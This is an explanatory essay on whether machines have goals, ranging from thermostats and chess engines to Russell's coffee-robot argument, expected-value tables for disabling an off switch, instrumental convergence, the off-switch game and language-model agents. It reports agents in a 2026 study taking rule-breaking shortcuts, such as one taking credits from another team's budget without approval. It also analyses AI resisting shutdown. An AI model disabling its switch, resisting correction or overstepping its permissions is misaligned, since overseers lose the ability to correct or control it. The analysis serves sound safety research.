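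### Purpose as feedback

The claim that some machines have purposes is older than the field of AI. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces one influential version to the war work of Julian Bigelow and Norbert Wiener, who were trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) then proposed a definition of purpose that covered both animals and machines. Wiener later warned about putting the wrong purpose into a machine.

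"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. The paper doesn't mention thermostats, but it gives a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine that is "intrinsically purposeful".

They rejected the view that every machine has a purpose in this sense. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its movement does not head towards any final condition. Somebody can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works. The torpedo is different because it uses negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct its course according to how far off it is. A thermostat also uses negative feedback. Its error is the difference between the set temperature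 and the measured one, and its signals tend to reduce that difference.

This definition separates the purpose somebody had in making a machine from the way the machine steers, two things that people often confuse. According to Shea, the torpedo has no purpose of its own, because engineers supplied its target. Rosenblueth and his co-authors could agree that engineers supplied the target and still call the torpedo's behaviour purposeful.

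They also divided purposeful behaviour by whether it relies on prediction. An amoeba follows the source of whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. By this standard, the thermostat resembles the amoeba because it reacts only to the current temperature. A chess engine is more like the cat because it responds to positions that have not yet come up on the board.

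The same analysis also explained failures. A machine that corrects its course too strongly will overshoot a moving light, swing back too far and miss by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

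Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not try to settle whether the torpedo feels anything, and their method could not have done so. They studied what goes into an object and what comes out, and deliberately left out its internal organisation. They also admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted as" is vague. This vagueness does little harm in the case of the thermostat, because anyone can open a window and see whether the heater runs for longer.

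### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs to thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He described a simple thermostat that switches the heat on a degree below its setting and off a degree above. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about anything else, including whether the heat is on or what it believes.

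McCarthy wrote that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He conceded that the benefit is modest for a thermostat, because people can understand one without talking about beliefs, and that he was making the claim partly as a provocation.

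McCarthy's better example was his own heating system. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Both guesses were wrong, because the fault was a stuck valve, but they gave him a sensible order in which to look for faults. The system had no information that its attempt to shut off the water had failed, much as the thermostat in the earlier example has no information about the unplugged heater. McCarthy and his household got round the problem by turning everything off, letting the house cool and then warming both floors together. He noted that the system was physically capable of doing the same but lacked "the knowledge or the will". He imagined a more advanced system that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and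 adapt to them.

McCarthy wrote that intelligent behaviour would not require human emotions such as love and hate, although programmers could probably make a machine exhibit them.

The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that any theory that gives thermostats beliefs must be false, because the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. He argued that if thermostats had beliefs in the same sense as people, minds would be everywhere, and the theory could no longer be used to distinguish a mind from a liver. In his view, people naturally describe thermostats in mental terms because tools are extensions of human purposes. In a later quotation, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the same three beliefs in answer, and says he admires McCarthy's courage.

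Searle's position is often summarized as the view that a thermostat has only "as-if" beliefs. In 1980 he called talk of a thermostat's beliefs metaphorical and didn't use the "as-if" label for it, but Murphy (2014) quotes his remarks about a thermostat and a carburettor under that heading. The same view applies to chess computers. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of lecture notes on one of his later articles, discusses the sentence "our chess playing computer wants to take the bishop" and says that any such state in the computer is at most derived from its programmers.

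McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that he had never said that all machinery has beliefs. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when that is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, which is sometimes true of thermostats. An adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool" it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child learns something true about what will happen. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need a number system to understand them. McCarthy (1983) rejected looser ascriptions, calling it silly to bash a computer terminal while shouting that it hates you.

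McCarthy and Searle could both predict what the thermostat would do, including how it would respond to the candle. They disagreed about whether successful prediction is enough to say that the thermostat literally has beliefs. Searle has the stronger case if "belief" implies a mental life like a person's, but McCarthy's use of the word is harder to fault if it only summarises how a machine responds.

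Searle's denial implies little about how a machine will behave. In his best-known argument, he imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, matching Chinese symbols by following rules written in English. To outsiders, the man's answers look like those of a native speaker, although he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer could also do what a Chinese speaker does without understanding anything. If he is right, a lack of understanding doesn't limit what a computer can do, so his denial doesn't show that a machine will be harmless.

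### What has to be added to a thermostat

Dennett took a position between them. In a 1981 paper, he argued that anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in detail by the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He admits that a lectern could count as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, because it stays there, which seems to make the definition too broad. But ascribing the belief adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew that the lectern would not move.

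A thermostat is only a slightly better case for the intentional stance. Engineers can understand how it works without the stance, which is at most a convenience for everyone else. Its supposed beliefs also have very little specific content. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and output. Dennett suggests replacing "the room is too cold" with "the A is too F", because nothing inside the device ties its states to rooms or heat.

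He then describes what one would have to add. The device could have several ways of finding out the temperature:

- an eye that can spot people huddling and shivering
- an ear, so that somebody can tell it how cold it is
- enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December

The thermostat could also have more ways to act, such as choosing a fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping around the doors. Each addition makes the device harder to use for another job. Dennett argues that its states would eventually be about heat and about this particular room, because nobody could imagine it working anywhere else.

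The enriched device would also cope better with an unplugged heater, because it could detect that people were still shivering and arrange for heat from somewhere else. Saying that it wants the room warm would then help someone predict its behaviour, since that description would fit many different actions that no single rule covers.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett turned this into a formal requirement, the unity condition, which says that talk of wants is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical explains the behaviour, and we don't need to say that the creature wants food. If an animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by many different signs, then "it wants food" may be the only description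 that covers all of them. The thermostat fails this test because a single rule about temperature covers everything it does. A chess engine does much better, since its moves respond to many different positions and often have little in common except that they help it win.

Dennett objected to the idea that wants exist only in the mind of the observer. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without thinking of the broker as wanting anything. They would still miss a real pattern, he argued, because the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, somebody who tracked every electrical signal in a computer running a chess engine could predict the engine's next move, but could miss that a different move would have led to the same checkmate.

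Russell also uses the chess program in *Human Compatible*, to support his argument about consciousness. In his 2022 essay, he mentions thermostats only in a list of things that can count as agents, along with humans, robots, software, corporations and nations.

### The laptop that warns about its battery

Simple machines can also be a reason not to read too much into what AI does. On December 30, 2025, the Guardian reported a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and AI pioneer, that AI was showing signs of self-preservation and humans should be ready to pull the plug. Virginia Dignum, who directs the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, replied a week later in a letter, published with two others as *AI Consciousness is a Red Herring in the Safety Debate* (Dignum, Robinson and Skidmore, 2026). She wrote that a laptop's low-battery warning is also a form of self-preservation,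 yet no one takes it as evidence that the laptop "wants to live".

Dignum and Bengio disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Dignum argued against treating resistance to shutdown as evidence of consciousness, but Bengio was not defending that inference. The Guardian quotes him as saying that the idea of chatbots becoming conscious is "going to drive bad decisions", and he opposed giving AI legal rights. Dignum agreed that people should take AI risks seriously and said that the real challenge is how humans design, deploy and govern these systems.

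Her example counts against inferring felt desire from self-protection, much as the heat-seeking missile counts against inferring a lack of goals from a lack of felt desire. Neither example shows how dangerous self-protection would be in a more capable machine. The laptop is harmless because its designers gave it a fixed response to a low battery, which is to prompt a person to act. If it could find power for itself and work around anyone who tried to stop it, people would have reason to worry whether or not it wanted to live.

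Dignum also writes that nobody has explained how "genuine goals" could arise from symbol manipulation. She may be right if "genuine" means felt, or the machine's own in Shea's sense. But a chess engine only manipulates symbols, and it still steers reliably towards checkmate.

### What neither machine can do

The thermostat and the chess engine, like the heat-seeking missile, count against step 2, but they don't show that machines in general are dangerous. Both lack abilities that the arguments about dangerous AI depend on.

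Neither a thermostat nor a chess engine has a model of the wider world. The thermostat registers only a temperature. The chess engine has a far richer model, but it covers only the board. The engine has no information about the room, the computer it runs on or the person it is playing, apart from that person's moves.

Both machines also have a limited range of actions. The thermostat can only switch the heater on or off. The engine searches thousands or millions of continuations, but they all consist of legal moves, so it cannot win by distracting its opponent or altering the file that records the position. It can safely pursue a win without regard for anything else, because no legal chess move can hurt anyone.

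Neither a thermostat nor a chess engine represents being switched off. If an engine is one move from checkmate when its opponent reaches for the power cable, it will go on calculating the checkmate until the power fails. Every branch of its search ends in a chess position, and none represents the computer losing power, so the engine cannot score that outcome as bad or choose a move to prevent it.

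## How a goal can lead to resisting shutdown without any fear of it

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing considered keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". AI researchers still often answer warnings by saying that people can always switch a machine off, and Pagel added that the machine would not mind. Stuart Russell replied in his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* with the example of a robot told only to fetch coffee. Unlike a chess engine, this robot has information about its own off switch. Russell argues that it would have a strong incentive to disable the switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, because it can't fetch coffee if it is "dead". On his account, nobody has to build in a wish to keep existing, because that wish follows from having a purpose.

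Russell is more direct about feeling in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He writes that a superintelligent machine will take steps to prevent a shutdown because it is pursuing the objective people gave it and knows that it will fail if it is off, not because it "wants to stay alive".

In the 2019 article, Russell also responds to Yann LeCun, whom he quotes as saying that AIs will not have self-preservation instincts or jealousy unless people build such emotions into them. Russell replies that machines will have self-preservation anyway, as a subgoal of whatever objective people do build in. His argument does not cover jealousy, which would not help a robot fetch coffee the way staying on does.

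### The incentive in numbers

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to a machine and failing is worth 0, and that there is a 0.1 chance that somebody will switch the machine off before it finishes. The machine can leave the switch alone or disable it, which takes some time and energy. Its expected value for each option is the average result, weighted by probability:

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
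|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Disable it at a cost of 0.05 | 1 − 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Disable it at a cost of 0.15 | 1 − 0.15 | 0.85 |

Let p be the chance of a shutdown, V the value of finishing, and c the value lost by disabling the switch. A machine that picks the highest expected value has an incentive to disable the switch whenever c is less than p × V. Here p × V is 0.1, so the machine will disable the switch if c is 0.05 and leave it alone if c is 0.15.

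The calculation has no term for how bad it is to be off. Shutdown matters only because it would leave the task unfinished. If people would restart the machine later, and finishing late is worth 0.8, then leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. Disabling it at a cost of 0.05 is worth only 0.95, so it would be a mistake. The same would be true if another machine could take over the job. Even without a restart or a replacement, disabling the switch would be no better than leaving it alone if the attempt worked only half the time, because both would be worth 0.9.

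Fear would strengthen the incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose the machine also counted a shutdown as a loss of 1 in itself, as a frightened animal might. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and disabling it would be the better choice even if doing so meant a loss of 0.15. Pagel is therefore right that a machine that does not mind a shutdown has one less reason to resist it, but it still has the reason that comes from its task.

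### When the argument applies

Russell's argument does not apply to every machine with a goal. It depends on four conditions:

- The machine plans ahead by comparing the likely results of different actions.
- Its model of the world includes the switch and what a shutdown would do to the task.
- It can do something about the switch, or about the person who might press it.
- Its objective does not count heavily against interfering.

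A chess engine plans ahead, and its scoring doesn't penalize interfering with the power supply, but its model and moves are limited to the board. A programmer could add "power off" to the situations the engine considers, score it as a loss, and give the engine control of the power supply. The same minimax search would then choose actions that kept the power on, even though the programmer had not added any feeling.

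Developers of general-purpose systems can hardly count on the second condition failing, because the text used to train language models contains plenty about switches, servers and shutdowns. They can do more about the fourth. In the example, where the system loses 0.05 by disabling the switch, a penalty of more than 0.05 for interfering would remove the incentive to disable it. The difficulty is that the penalty has to cover every way of preventing a shutdown, including hiding from the person or talking them out of it.

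Developers could also make the system discard any plan that interferes with the switch, without weighing the plan's value. Alex Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on where instrumental goals come from, discusses constraints of this kind in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. By "psychology" Turner means anything that affects how an AI system computes its next action, whether or not it has feelings. A system with a correct safety constraint would not produce dangerous plans, but it would succeed less often, and Turner calls the difference in its chance of success the alignment tax. If disabling the switch did not itself lower the robot's chance of success, the tax in the coffee example would be 0.1, because the constrained robot would finish with probability 0.9 instead of 1. The size of the tax depends on the world, while whether a system will accept it depends on how the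 system chooses plans.

### The general claim about instrumental goals

The coffee example would work with almost any other task that takes time. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different objectives would tend to protect themselves, and Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue five things, because these would help them succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations": self-preservation, keeping their goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

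Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in a review of arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, give the example of a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money is not part of that goal, but the system could use it to hire research assistants or pay for computers. They also explain that the thesis covers a wide range of goals rather than all goals because assets like money are less useful to a system whose goal is to do nothing. Russell makes a stronger claim in a set of slides, that continued existence improves the odds of success for "any primary goal", but this cannot be right for a machine whose goal is to be switched off.

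Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain how this endangers people. When people discover that they have given an AI system the wrong objective, they will try to shut it down or change its goals. A system that protects itself and its goals will then resist their attempt to correct the mistake.

This argument requires an AI to pursue goals in a functional sense, but Bales and colleagues note that it doesn't require the AI to be conscious. It also doesn't require the AI to have evolved, which conflicts with the philosopher Maarten Boudry's claim that self-preservation needs evolution.

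### Counting preferences

In 2021 Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that most goals favour keeping options open, and staying on is one way to do that. As a simple example, suppose that shutdown leads to outcome A, while a machine that stays on can choose between B and C. Suppose also that, since nobody knows the machine's preferences, all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally likely. B or C ranks first in four of the six, so there is a two-in-three chance that the machine has to stay on to get its favourite outcome. If staying on gave it a choice of nine outcomes instead of two, the chance would rise to nine in ten.

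These proportions depend on how we divide up the outcomes. After a shutdown, people might repair the machine or scrap it. If the machine's preferences distinguish between these, and it can influence which happens, there are two outcomes on each side and the proportion falls to one half. Even if staying on leads to more outcomes, the machine might prefer B to A so slightly that no effort to stay on would be worthwhile.

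*What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, cites several attempts, published between 2015 and 2023, to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power. It examines how far they bear on the likelihood that AI may soon pose an existential risk. Turner has also become more explicit about what such proofs assume, writing in the later essay on AI psychology that they depend on how a system turns a goal into a plan, as well as on which goals it might have.

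Turner was replying to people who think the danger lies in the plans themselves. Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that if someone chose at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as building a fast computer emulation of a whole brain, carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone. Turner objects that real systems do not choose plans at random, and that an AI averse to lying would choose a different plan from an AI that hates people.

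One reader compared Bensinger's claim to closing a door between two containers of gas. Almost every arrangement of the particles leaves about half on each side, so nobody who shuts the door will trap 55% of them on the left, even though a sufficiently clever device could. The comparison explains why it isn't enough to say that a safe plan is possible. But developers select among AI systems in training, which has no equivalent in the gas example, so counting all possible plans is weaker evidence about what a trained system will do.

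### How little follows from rationality alone

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the most detailed criticism of the general claim in *Instrumental Convergence?*. Gallow grants that a superintelligent machine, called Sia in the paper, will have desires, and supposes that we know nothing about them. Gallow represents these desires as numbers, one for each way the world could turn out, and draws the numbers at random. High values are as likely as low ones, and knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. If Sia is perfectly rational, what it will do then depends only on the decision it faces.

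In a one-off decision between any two acts, including preventing a shutdown and allowing it, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. The advantage of staying on in the counting argument comes entirely from the machine being able to choose between B and C later. Suppose instead that chance decides between them, with equal probability. Staying on is then worth the average of two random numbers, which is as likely to be below the value of A as above it. The machine therefore prefers to stay on only half the time, down from two times in three.

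Gallow does find a bias of this sort in decisions with several stages. For example, if a game offers one prize a day and ends when a prize is taken, only one plan takes the first day's prize, and all the others begin by waiting. So Sia will probably wait on the first day if it can make a plan and stick to it. But Gallow warns that choices that leave more options open don't always protect Sia's survival or give it more power.

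Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires unchanged, and another towards acts that leave less to chance. The second bias arises because an act with only one possible outcome has the full value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low, while an act with many possible outcomes has an average of their values. The best option is therefore more often one with a single possible outcome. The bias can be small, as in an example where Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. It could even favour shutdown, because a highly novel and disruptive machine may leave more to chance by staying on than by shutting down.

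Much of Gallow's criticism does not depend on random desires. Bostrom infers that an agent is likely to pursue something from the claim that it would be useful to have. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help with many of a person's aims, but most people would be unwise to spend their lives trying to become one. A machine sent out for a quart of milk has no need to hoard resources, and doing so would only delay the milk. Likewise, when disabling the off switch carries a penalty of 0.15, staying on is still useful to the machine, but trying to guarantee it is irrational.

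Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. Bales and colleagues reply that the negative results depend on assuming that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. But developers train systems to finish tasks, and most tasks require the system to keep running until it finishes. Someone who knows that a robot's goal is to fetch coffee can work out its incentives directly, without averaging over all the other goals it could have had. Gallow acknowledges that training an AI for a task makes a desire to perform it more likely, but sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

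The reply also weakens the counting argument, which relies on random preferences too. Bales and colleagues draw a related lesson from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observes that safety will depend on the specific goals future systems develop. The general claim about instrumental goals could be true of most possible goals and still be irrelevant to those systems.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, accepts that some AI systems may seek power but questions how far they would go. A parent needs some resources to look after a child, but it doesn't follow that more power is always worth pursuing. An AI system might likewise have other goals, such as deferring to people or avoiding violent conflict, that outweigh the benefits of power. Svarc argues that predicting catastrophe requires defending the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best option overall is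 to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. Russell's coffee robot example avoids this difficulty because the robot is stipulated to have no goal except coffee, so it has no other goal that could outweigh the benefits of power. The example doesn't show whether anybody will build a capable machine with so narrow a goal.

### The charge of incoherence

Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted on the forum LessWrong on October 23, 2026. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, argues that people have used the concept so vaguely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the world, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Arepo argues that the best interpretation he or she can find predicts the behaviour of AI systems much less well than a good general model should, and counts the concept among sweeping predictions that people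 made before they had any evidence, which have rarely come true. Arepo also warns that people who worry about an AI takeover give too much weight to scenarios based on the concept, and that these scenarios might even do harm by helping to justify warlike and nationalistic sentiment.

The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. "AI systems will seek power" could mean that power would be useful to them, that they will try to get it, or that they will try at any cost, and Gallow and Svarc both show how easily an argument slides from one meaning to another. They state each claim separately, which suggests that the concept can be made clearer. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* similarly rejects one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals, and leaves the case for avoiding shutdown to be judged separately.

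Russell's argument would survive even if Arepo were right about the general concept, because it can be stated for one machine at a time. For a machine with a specified objective, it predicts that interference should become more common as shutdown becomes more likely, and less common the more that interfering would itself set back the objective. This prediction could be false of a given system, and researchers have begun to run shutdown experiments on real models. Arepo's objection is stronger against people who treat the general claim as a forecast without specifying and testing it for particular systems.

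### A machine that lets people switch it off

The coffee robot resists shutdown because it is certain that fetching coffee is the right thing to do. In the 2016 article, Russell proposed a machine whose only purpose would be to realise human values, but which would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, put this idea into mathematical form. It describes a robot that has a plan and three options. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can show the human the plan and wait for them to let it go ahead or switch it off.

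Suppose the robot puts a probability of 0.6 on the plan being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 on its being worth −10. Suppose also that the human knows which it is and will stop the plan if it is bad. The options are then worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting. On average, it gains 4 more than it would by acting at once, because the human saves it from a loss of 10 in the four cases out of ten where the plan is bad. This robot keeps its off switch working for the same kind of reason that the coffee robot disables one, because that choice has the higher expected value. Neither robot needs a feeling such as humility or fear to make its choice.

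The robot gains by waiting only if the human's decision depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning were equally likely to stop the robot whether the plan was good or bad, waiting would be worth less than the 2 it could get by acting. With a 0.6 chance of escaping the lightning, waiting would be worth 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that AI researchers usually have a machine replace its uncertainty about an action's value with the average. This robot would then value its plan at 2 and have no reason to consult anyone. The shortcut is safe only when the machine cannot learn any more about what its goal should be, and it could learn more from a person reaching for the off switch.

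"The Off-Switch Game" contrasts its result with earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust a machine's objective so that it would accept a shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, a robot that is uncertain about what a rational human wants strictly prefers to leave the choice to the human, and it has no incentive to switch itself off.

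The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human judges the plan correctly with probability r, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × r × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − r) × (−10), which simplifies to 10r − 4. This exceeds 2, the value of acting without asking, only if r is above 0.6. If the human is right nine times out of ten, waiting is worth 5. If the human guesses at random, it is worth only 1, and the robot does better to act without asking. Even a sensible person may have to guess if they cannot see what the plan will do.

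When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot has reason to defer only if the human is right more often than the robot expects its plan to be good. A human who is right nine times out of ten is reliable enough when the robot's confidence is 0.6, but not if the robot learns more and its confidence rises to 0.95. A completely certain robot defers only to a human who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by waiting. The coffee robot is in much the same position, because it is sure of its task and treats any shutdown as a mistake.

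Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes wrong to defer to a person. If an autonomous car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, they write, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor. Their calculations assume that people err mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of belief and human error.

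Russell wrote in 2016 that the machine may never become completely certain about human values, which would leave it some reason to defer. But under the rule, a little doubt is not enough, because a robot that is 99% sure of its plan will bypass a human who is right 98% of the time.

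## Whether language-model agents pursue goals in this sense

The coffee robot and the robot in the off-switch game are defined as having goals. Nobody writes a goal into a language model in this way, so researchers have to test whether agents built from language models functionally pursue goals, and how far they will go to achieve them.

### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict how documents continue. Much of the text is by or about people who are pursuing something, so the model learns to imitate goal pursuit, but at this stage only accurate prediction improves its score. If someone asks such a model to repair some code, it might reply with a repair, or with three more requests for repairs, because web pages often list several such requests together.

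Developers then use reinforcement learning, which means letting the model attempt tasks and strengthening whatever led to success. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two of them pass the tests. A common method gives each attempt a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing, and subtracts the average:

advantage = reward − average reward

The average here is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training software then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the word choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. It repeats this over many tasks.

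The method rewards persistence even if the developers never ask for it. If the model always fails when it stops at the first error message, but sometimes passes when it reads the message and tries something else, training makes the second behavior more likely. Because the tests check only the result, the method also reinforces any way of passing them that the developers did not have in mind.

After all this training, the model still only produces text. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. It emits a request and nothing more, and whether an email goes out depends on the program that holds the account. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop:

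1. The program gives the model the task and a list of available actions.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and names an action.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and names another action, and so on until it reports that the task is finished.

The code-repairing agent in the earlier example works this way. Any steering it does comes from the model and the program together.

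### Soares's claim about long tasks

In 2023 Nate Soares argued that being good at long tasks is more or less the same thing as wanting things "in the behaviorist sense". He thought it was no coincidence that the language models of the time were bad at projects such as large feats of engineering and also did not seem to want much. The world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long project completely in advance, so a system that finishes one has to notice when something goes wrong and find a way around it while still pursuing the same goal.

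He gave the example of a blender. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without claiming to know anything about its inner life.

Soares's second claim was that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, though he admitted giving even less argument for this. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. He warned that a machine that is very good at removing obstacles and has acquired the wrong target would treat someone who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

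The main objection was that a system can answer "How would one get X?" very well without steering towards X, and would answer the same question about Y equally well. People can also work out how to commit a crime without intending to commit it. If a system's target is whatever the user last typed, the user can replace it by typing something else, whereas the arguments about AI risk assume that people cannot control or test what the system wants. On this view, Soares had defined wanting so broadly that any competent assistant has it, then drawn conclusions that hold only for a much narrower kind of wanting.

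The objection is right about a model that answers one question and stops. It applies less to an agent, in which a program repeatedly prompts the model for the next action and carries it out. Some of Soares's readers argued at the time that someone who examines only the model may find nothing that looks like a worrying want, but may find one by examining the model together with the program that runs it. The objection still matters for control, because an agent that pursues only the task in its instructions is safer than one that keeps pursuing its own goal when the instructions change.

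### What later agents do when something blocks them

Agents have since become far better at long tasks, and they do look for ways round obstacles. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven tasks of the kind a company might give a remote assistant, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task could be completed by an official procedure or by a shortcut, and in most versions the shortcut broke the rules. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, but agents could find it by looking through the files and tools.

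Over 1,680 runs, the agents took a shortcut 86 times, or 5.1%. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, this rose to 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. In one such run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team's budget without the required approval. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

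Two other comparisons suggest that the agents took shortcuts because the shortcuts were useful. In versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 points less often when it would not help with the task. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that in 89% of the cases they could confirm from the records, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

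This is functional goal pursuit, but agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs where the official procedure was blocked. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of all the shortcuts, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The tasks were also short, so they do not test whether wanting increases as systems become able to finish longer tasks.

The results support Soares's first claim better than his second. The agents were using forbidden methods to pursue tasks that people had given them. Gowers cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as proof that AI can have wants of the worrying kind. In that incident, OpenAI's agents were trying to get passing results on a set of cybersecurity test tasks, many of which were unintentionally impossible, according to Cheung.

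### Putting a number on goal-directedness

One of Soares's readers forecast that AI would soon write good novels while remaining as tool-like as GPT-4. Others replied that nobody knew how to measure whether a system was tool-like, and that most of the disagreement came from this.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure from Dennett's intentional stance. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, it is:

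MEG = max over β of E[log p(a)] − log(1/n)

where p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all the options

U(a) is the expected value of option a to a system with that goal. β sets how reliably the system is predicted to pick the better options. At β = 0 the prediction is a random guess, and as β grows, the predicted probability of the best option rises. E is the average over the system's actual choices, and log is the natural logarithm. For a series of choices, the terms are added up.

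Take a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 to running towards the cheese. Then:

- Average for the prediction: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- Random guess: log(1/2) = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

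A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that ran left or right at random would score 0. A mouse that always fled from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's location explains its movements just as well.

The measure deals with some of the older puzzles. Dennett's lectern scores 0 because it has only one option, staying where it is, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect, so a thermostat scores 0 for room temperature once its heater is unplugged. Success at an easy task earns a low score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, a perfect player's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would have reached it.

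The measure has two limits that matter for language models. First, someone has to choose which outcomes to measure, and a bad choice makes the result meaningless. For example, any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring how goal-directed a model is towards its own text would reveal little. Second, the measure cannot always distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. An agent that can finish its work only by staying on could therefore appear to have staying on as its goal.

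### Tests of skill and effort

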